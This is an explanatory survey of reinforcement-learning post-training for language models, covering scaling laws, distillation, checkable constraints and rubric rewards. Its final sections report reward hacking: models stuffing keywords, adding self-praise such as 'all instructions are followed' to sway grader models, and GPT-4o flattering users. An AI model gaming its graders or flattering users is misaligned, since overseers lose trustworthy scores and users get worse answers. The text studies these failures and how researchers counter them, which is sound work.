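Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of size in more detail in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They ran GRPO on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, using about 50,000 mathematics problems, and tested them on 500 others. Writing $L$ for the share of test problems a model gets wrong, $N$ for its size and $C$ for RL compute, they found

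$$\log L = -k(N) \log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}.$$

The term $E(N)$ sets the starting level, and $k$ measures how efficiently the model learns. With $k = 0.1$, ten times more compute removes about a fifth of the errors. Efficiency grows almost in proportion to model size $N$ while $N$ is far below $N_0$, reaches half its maximum at $N_0$, and then levels off. In these experiments, the benefit of adding parameters shrank noticeably beyond 32 billion parameters.

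With the same compute, larger models generally did better than smaller ones. Of the two largest, however, the 32-billion-parameter model led at first, and the 72-billion-parameter model overtook it later. The smaller model needs less than half as many operations per token, so it completes more than twice as many training steps with the same compute.

Both formulas are smooth by construction, with no threshold in model size or compute, so they could miss a small jump. But Tan and colleagues' curves explained over 99% of the variance, both for Qwen models and for Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, which leaves little room for a sudden change within the range. The result doesn't cover models that never solve a training problem. Even the smallest Qwen2.5 model could solve some, because its pretraining included enough mathematics.

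The finding seems to contradict Gao's and Hou's experiments, in which larger policies gained less from RLHF. Part of the difference comes from how the gains were measured. Removing a fifth of a model's errors adds 12 points if the model starts at 40% correct but only 4 if it starts at 80%, so a large model can be more efficient by Tan's measure and still gain fewer points. The rewards also differed, since Gao and Hou used learned reward models.

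Tan and colleagues also found that data was less of a constraint than compute. Repeating a smaller set of problems up to 25 times did no significant harm, though 100 repetitions led to overfitting. The models improved on other mathematics tests but barely on programming and science questions, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. This fits a guess in Ord's essay that RL teaches narrow skills in depth, while pretraining gives a model broad abilities.

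### Dividing a budget between pretraining and RL

A developer with a fixed budget must also decide how much of it to use for pretraining before RL begins. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with small chess models, because chess moves are easy to check and the models take little compute to train. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on lines of possible play, and then ran GRPO on chess puzzles, starting from checkpoints of four model sizes.

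Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and models pretrained on more data improved faster during it. For accuracy on a single attempt, it was best to use nearly all of a small compute budget for pretraining. As the budget grew, the best share for RL rose, from 5% to 32% for the model with 20 million parameters. For the chance of solving a puzzle within 16 attempts, more pretraining was often the better use of compute. A language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, also improved faster during RL after longer pretraining.

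These results agree with the direction laboratories have moved, but RL's share of the budget need not keep rising. In the simplified mathematical model in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share for RL rises and then falls as the total budget grows, and pretraining always gets the largest share. If pretraining quality is fixed, extra budget for fine-tuning should go increasingly to SFT.

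Smooth curves may also depend on the tasks researchers choose. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to play two video games and could predict results at up to a hundred times more compute. But raw game scores rose unevenly, so they had to rank the networks against one another to get a smooth measure. In one game, the best model size shrank for a while as compute grew. They argue that not every RL environment has a scaling law, so a curve fitted to mathematics problems is weak evidence about what more compute would do for a task such as writing advice.

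### How soon RL becomes too expensive

Ord made the best-known case against further scaling in a second essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, written in November 2025. It relies on two charts that OpenAI published with o1. In one, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raises accuracy on AIME from about 33% to 66%. In the other, a hundredfold increase in inference compute, which lets the model write more before it answers, raises accuracy from about 20% to 80%. The RL line is about half as steep, so Ord concludes that matching the effect of 100 times more inference compute takes 10,000 times more RL compute.

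A similar chart for o3 shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as compute increases 10,000-fold, which roughly confirms the slope. Ten thousand is a round number, though, since a 60-point gain takes about 4,000 times more compute at the o1 chart's rate and about 7,000 times more at the o3 chart's rate.

Such poor returns were still worth paying for while RL was a tiny part of the total cost. In Ord's example, raising RL compute tenfold takes the cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pretraining alone, and improves results as much as having the model write three times as much for every user. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and the one after that by nearly 10. Ord expected RL compute to grow by perhaps another factor of 10 or 100 before cheap progress from RL ended. After that, most gains would have to come from longer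 reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that inference is often the cheaper way to solve a task that a model can already solve with enough effort. But it questions the RL estimate, which comes from a few points on charts whose axes mostly lack numbers. Better methods can also make the line steeper. ScaleRL's slope was more than twice that of ordinary GRPO, though at far smaller budgets than OpenAI's. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases in compute needed for the same gain, so a 10,000-fold increase becomes a 100-fold one.

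Epoch AI also disputes that longer reasoning stays expensive. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. On the FrontierMath benchmark, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that score in December, at roughly a third of the cost.

Ord's arithmetic about parity holds whatever the slope is. The 10,000-fold figure is much less certain, and outsiders can't easily update it because companies tend to keep their training curves secret. All of these estimates are for difficult reasoning tasks. An RL stage like InstructGPT's, which used less than 2% as much compute as pretraining, could grow tenfold without changing the total cost much. The obstacle there was the accuracy of the reward model.

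### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation uses much less compute than reinforcement learning because it gives feedback on every token instead of a single score for the whole answer. Like SDFT, it trains the student to match a teacher's predictions on the student's own answers, but its teacher is a separate model.

Suppose the student gives a wrong digit a probability of 0.5 and writes it, while the teacher gives that digit a probability of 0.01. One version of the method treats $\log(\pi_{\text{teacher}}/\pi_\theta)$ as the advantage of that token, here $\log 0.02$, or −3.9. The earlier tokens, to which the two models give similar probabilities, get an advantage near zero. A pass/fail score would have lowered the probability of the whole answer, including the correct steps.

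DeepSeek has adopted this method on a large scale. For V3.2, it trained specialist models with RL in areas such as mathematics and programming, used their answers as demonstrations for a general model, and then ran another RL stage on all the areas together. The fine-tuned model came out only slightly below the specialists, and RL closed the gap. In its successor, as *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains, on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists entirely replaced that last RL stage. With $w_i$ as the weight on specialist $i$, the loss is

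$$L(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big).$$

DeepSeek compares the student's and teachers' probabilities for the entire vocabulary at each position, not just for the token the student wrote. This makes training more stable, but it requires handling over 100,000 numbers per token and loading very large teacher models from storage as needed.

DeepSeek trained each specialist with SFT and then GRPO, so it still had to do RL, only earlier and separately for each specialist. A developer who can use somebody else's teacher saves the most. That developer needs the teacher's probabilities for text the student has written. Downloadable models provide these, but commercial chatbots usually don't. Training Alpaca, by contrast, required only the text of text-davinci-003's answers.

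## Training instruction following with checkable constraints and rubrics, 2025 to 2026

Most of the growth in RL compute went into mathematics, code and agent tasks, but RL can also train models on some ordinary instructions that a program can check, such as "under 100 words" or "no commas". In 2025, RL on such constraints made models with 7 or 8 billion parameters follow them far more often. For instructions a program can't check, developers had language models grade answers against written criteria. Under both kinds of reward, models also learned to score well with worse answers.

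### Constraints that a program can check

A few lines of code can check all three constraints in the prompt "Write a recipe for tiramisu in under 100 words, use no commas, and mention espresso at least three times". If each constraint is worth one point, a 90-word recipe with two commas and three mentions of espresso scores 2. If four answers to the prompt score 3, 2, 2 and 1, GRPO, which compares answers within a group, gives them advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, without anyone having to write a good recipe as an example.

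The standard test of this skill, IFEval, has 541 prompts based on 25 constraint templates. By 2025 many models scored above 80%, including some with only 2 billion parameters. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that most models had overfitted to those templates. Their test, IFBench, attaches 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, to 300 unpublished user prompts. Leading models such as Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50% on it.

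The team wrote another 29 constraints for training, added IFEval's 25, and used GRPO to train versions of Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Training of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| SFT, then RL on constraints | 85.8 | 28.6 | – |
| SFT, DPO, then RL on constraints (best run) | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
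| SFT, DPO, then RL on constraints plus a reward model | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

RL raised the SFT model's score by 13 points on IFEval, whose templates were in the training data, and by 8 points on the unseen constraints of IFBench. More than half of the gain carried over to IFBench, though with 300 prompts the standard error of the gain there is about 3.5 points. The best run scored 19 points higher than the DPO model on IFBench.

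Variety in the training constraints helped. Training on up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training on fewer, even though the test prompts had at most three. The model also did worse when, for example, it was trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20 than when the ranges overlapped, so it apparently hadn't learned to follow whatever limit the prompt stated.

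These gains don't measure the effect of RL alone, because the SFT model had not trained on the new prompts and constraints. The researchers ran DPO on the same prompts, but not SFT. GRPO clearly beat DPO on IFEval (85.8 to 76.9), but its lead on IFBench (28.6 to 25.2) could be chance. Good demonstrations would have been hard to find for this data. When the team sampled answers from five other models, even the best model met every constraint on only 26% of the prompts, mostly the easy ones. RL can reward a successful answer to a hard prompt whenever the model in training produces one.

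RL also worked without SFT. The Llama 3.1 8B base model, trained with RL alone, scored 88.2 on IFEval and 54.1 on IFBench. Its score on IFBench, which tests unseen constraints, was well above that of the best Tülu run. The base models reasoned at length before answering, which may explain the difference. But a Qwen2.5 7B base model trained the same way, with similar scores on both tests, won only 1.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, so it followed constraints well but was a very poor general assistant.

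### Answers that satisfy only the constraint

The answer "espresso espresso espresso" earns all three points for the tiramisu prompt. Pyatkin and colleagues report a real case in which the task was to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, using certain keywords and at least 972 words. The trained model repeated the keywords over and over and never addressed the problem.

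Milder damage was more widespread. The best run lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 33.5 to 21.3. When GPT-4.1 judged answers to the test prompts with the constraints removed, it scored the pre-RL model higher.

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to fix this with a reward model. An answer that meets at least one constraint gains a point if the reward model scores it above a threshold and loses half a point otherwise. The three-espresso answer then scores 2.5, while a good recipe that breaks one constraint scores 3. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but the gain on IFBench shrank from 19 points to 4.5. It may have shrunk partly because the run was fairly short and sampled half as many answers per prompt.

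*VerIF* (2025) also combines code that scores constraints such as length with a language model that scores content and style. Its model scored 84.5 on IFEval, compared with 76.2 without the code and 74.7 without the language model.

### Checklists and rubrics

A rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria for judging answers to one prompt. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, give an example about hiking in the Ozarks. The user wants five to eight hikes, ordered by duration, with each trail's name in a bold, italic and underlined header. An expert turned the conversation into seven criteria. The model's answer met six and failed the other because its headers were only bold.

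The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets,

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, g_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if a grader model judges that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. With equal weights, the hiking answer would earn 6/7, or 0.86. He and colleagues instead gave a reward of 1 only to answers that met every criterion, so this one would earn nothing. On their benchmark, this raised the score of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick from 51.4 to 58.1, while partial credit raised it to 53.6. The benchmark itself gives no partial credit, which favours the strict reward. The experiment had no SFT baseline.

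*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to write checklists for 130,000 real user requests. The large model then used the checklists to grade pairs of answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with help from code where possible. The smaller model was trained on these pairs with DPO and compared with a baseline trained to copy the large model's answers.

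| | IFEval | InFoBench (detailed requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 75.0 | 78.1 |
| After SFT on the 72B model's answers | 66.9 | 73.5 |
| After DPO on checklist scores | 77.3 | 84.1 |

The same teacher therefore hurt the student when it supplied demonstrations but helped when it graded responses. The developer had already post-trained the student, and copying the teacher may have undone some of that training. When training began from the base model, SFT on user conversations also helped, and checklist training beat it by only one point on InFoBench (80.5 to 79.5), though by five on IFEval.

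In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. SFT on expert answers scored 20.4% on held-out conversations, and RL with a grader that simply rated each answer from 1 to 10 scored 23.9%. RL scored 31.7% when the grader also had an expert answer for comparison, and 35.9% when it had a rubric derived from that answer. So 12 of the 15.5 points gained over SFT came from telling the grader what to look for. The test also uses rubrics, which probably inflates the scores of models trained with them.

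### The same demonstrations used as a reward

A rubric contains information that ordinary demonstrations may lack, so these comparisons change the data along with the method. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, kept the data the same. Their models answered the prompts of an SFT dataset, and the reward was the similarity between each answer $y$ and the demonstration $y^*$:

$$r(y, y^*) = \frac{E(y) \cdot E(y^*)}{\|E(y)\|\,\|E(y^*)\|}.$$

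Here $E$ is an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In the moon-landing example, with the simple explanation as the demonstration, the explanation for adults would score fairly high and the list of further requests would score low, whereas SFT does not distinguish between the two.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on 100,000 demonstrations from each of two datasets, Tülu and Infinity, and tested them on 18 benchmarks. The table shows the number of benchmarks on which RLSR did at least as well as SFT and, for comparison, the number on which the untuned base model beat SFT.

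| Benchmarks out of 18 | Llama-8B | Qwen-7B | Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLSR against SFT, Tülu data | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| Base model against SFT, Tülu data | 9 | 14 | 10 |
| RLSR against SFT, Infinity data | 16 | 14 | 9 |
| Base model against SFT, Infinity data | 12 | 13 | 8 |

Much of RLSR's advantage over SFT comes from forgetting less of what the base models could already do, which fits the finding of Shenfeld and colleagues in *RL's Razor*. Most of the benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or code, and SFT often lowered the base models' scores on them. On the Tülu data, for example, SFT cut Llama's MMLU score from 65.4 to 57.0, while RLSR left it at 65.0. The SFT runs used one learning rate for all models, at least ten times that of the RL runs, and a lower rate might have lowered the scores less.

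The gain was smallest for the 32-billion-parameter model on the Infinity data. The researchers attribute this to the embedding model, which had 33 million parameters and processed only the first 512 tokens of an answer. With an 8-billion-parameter embedding model, the count for Qwen-32B rose from 13 to 15 on the Tülu data and from 9 to 12 on Infinity, which supports their explanation. However, SFT on the Infinity data had also harmed the largest model less, leaving less room for easy improvement. Neither explanation implies that RL works worse on large models.

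On the two tests closest to instruction following, RLSR and SFT had opposite strengths. These are the results with the Tülu data and the small embedding model:

| | Llama-8B | Qwen-7B | Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, base model | 18.0 | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| IFEval, SFT | 58.4 | 56.7 | 68.2 |
| IFEval, RLSR | 20.6 | 53.6 | 60.3 |
| IFEval, SFT then RLSR | 62.7 | 66.7 | 75.5 |
| AlpacaEval, SFT | 4.1 | 8.3 | 14.1 |
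| AlpacaEval, RLSR | 8.6 | 16.4 | 19.1 |
| AlpacaEval, SFT then RLSR | 10.8 | 15.7 | 19.4 |

RLSR alone barely improved Llama's ability to follow exact constraints. A likely reason is that a stray comma hardly changes a text's meaning, so it hardly changes the reward. On general requests, RLSR roughly doubled the win rate of the two smaller models. However, the ranking of RLSR and SFT depends on the dataset. With the Infinity data, RLSR beat SFT on IFEval for both Qwen models but lost to it on AlpacaEval for Llama-8B and Qwen-32B. SFT followed by RLSR is the safer choice because it beat SFT alone on AlpacaEval for every model and dataset, though it takes more compute.

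### SFT first, then RL

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of research on both methods, recommend SFT when a model is unfamiliar with a task or rarely produces answers worth rewarding. They write that when a developer can train a reliable reward model, SFT followed by RL is common practice and achieves the highest reported scores. Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1 were both trained in this order, although R1 went through it twice.

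A good SFT model is not always a good starting point for RL. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, compared SFT with on-policy distillation as preparation for RL on rubrics. In both cases the teacher was a larger model that could see the rubric. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as shares of the available rubric points:

| | HealthBench | ResearchQA | RubricHub Science |
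|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.513 | 0.598 | 0.682 |
| RL | 0.583 | 0.672 | 0.651 |
| SFT, then RL | 0.607 | 0.721 | 0.815 |
| On-policy distillation, then RL | 0.673 | 0.797 | 0.829 |

Llama 3.1 8B scored lower on HealthBench when SFT preceded RL (0.526) than with RL alone (0.602). Longer SFT led to lower scores after RL for both this model and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers suggest that SFT concentrates probability on the teacher's particular answers, which leaves less variety for RL to select from. Their measurements on a 3-billion-parameter model are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

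How developers weight the demonstrations can matter as much. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reweights the SFT loss to correct for the difference between the model that wrote the demonstrations and the model being trained. For a base model with 0.6 billion parameters, this raised the IFEval score after GRPO from 37.3% to 57.7% and the IFBench score from 16.7% to 29.6%.

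Other methods merge SFT and RL into one stage. Jiang and colleagues describe one in which the model learns the opening of a demonstration with the SFT loss, then writes the rest itself and learns from the reward. Another uses RL while the model is succeeding and SFT on demonstrations when it is not. Both help when every answer in a group is wrong, a case in which GRPO alone gives no learning signal.

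*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one loss for pretraining, SFT and RL. Every token has a weight in the ordinary log-likelihood loss. Demonstrations get a weight of 1, the model's wrong answers get 0, and its correct answers get $1/\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the share of sampled answers to that prompt that were correct. If two answers out of sixteen are correct, each gets a weight of 8. Developers can mix all three kinds of data in any proportion, much as OpenAI mixed pretraining text into RL for InstructGPT. In a controlled test with a 124-million-parameter model, mixing the data produced higher accuracy than training in separate stages with the same total compute. The test used reasoning puzzles, so it is only weak evidence about instruction following.

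### Fooling the grader and flattering the user

When the grader is a language model, a policy can raise its reward by writing text that influences the grader's score without improving the answer. In early training runs at Meta, Llama 4 Maverick began adding sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. He et al. stopped this by fine-tuning the grader on human judgements and adding two criteria to every rubric, one against self-praise and one against truncated answers.

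The on-policy distillation experiments of Wang and colleagues show how badly this can distort a score. After 600 steps of RL on science questions, 75% of the answers from the model that had started with SFT contained phrases about their own correctness, length or fit to the rubric. One answer described the required derivation instead of giving it, stated that it met the criteria, and received full marks. When the researchers told the same grader to ignore such claims, this model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the average for the model prepared by on-policy distillation fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. The SFT demonstrations came from a teacher that was trying to satisfy a rubric, and RL may have amplified some of its phrasing.

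A stronger grader removes much of the reward hacking. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies against a weak grader and a strong one, and had three frontier models check the results. In medicine, among the criteria for which a policy had newly begun to earn credit, the share that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader to about the same extent.

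Even a strong grader can only enforce what the rubric mentions. Judges given the rubric preferred the policy trained with the strong grader to the pre-RL model, but judges without the rubric preferred the pre-RL model. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most criteria reward including something, so adding more claims tends to raise the score. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair such defects in the rubric before training begins, and it describes another method that hides a random subset of the criteria at each step.

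Models can exploit people's approval in the same way. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of its release because the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and bad ideas. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Users in a small trial had seemed to like the update, and OpenAI's checks before release did not include a specific test for flattery. Users who enjoy agreement will rate it highly, so more training on their ratings makes the problem worse.
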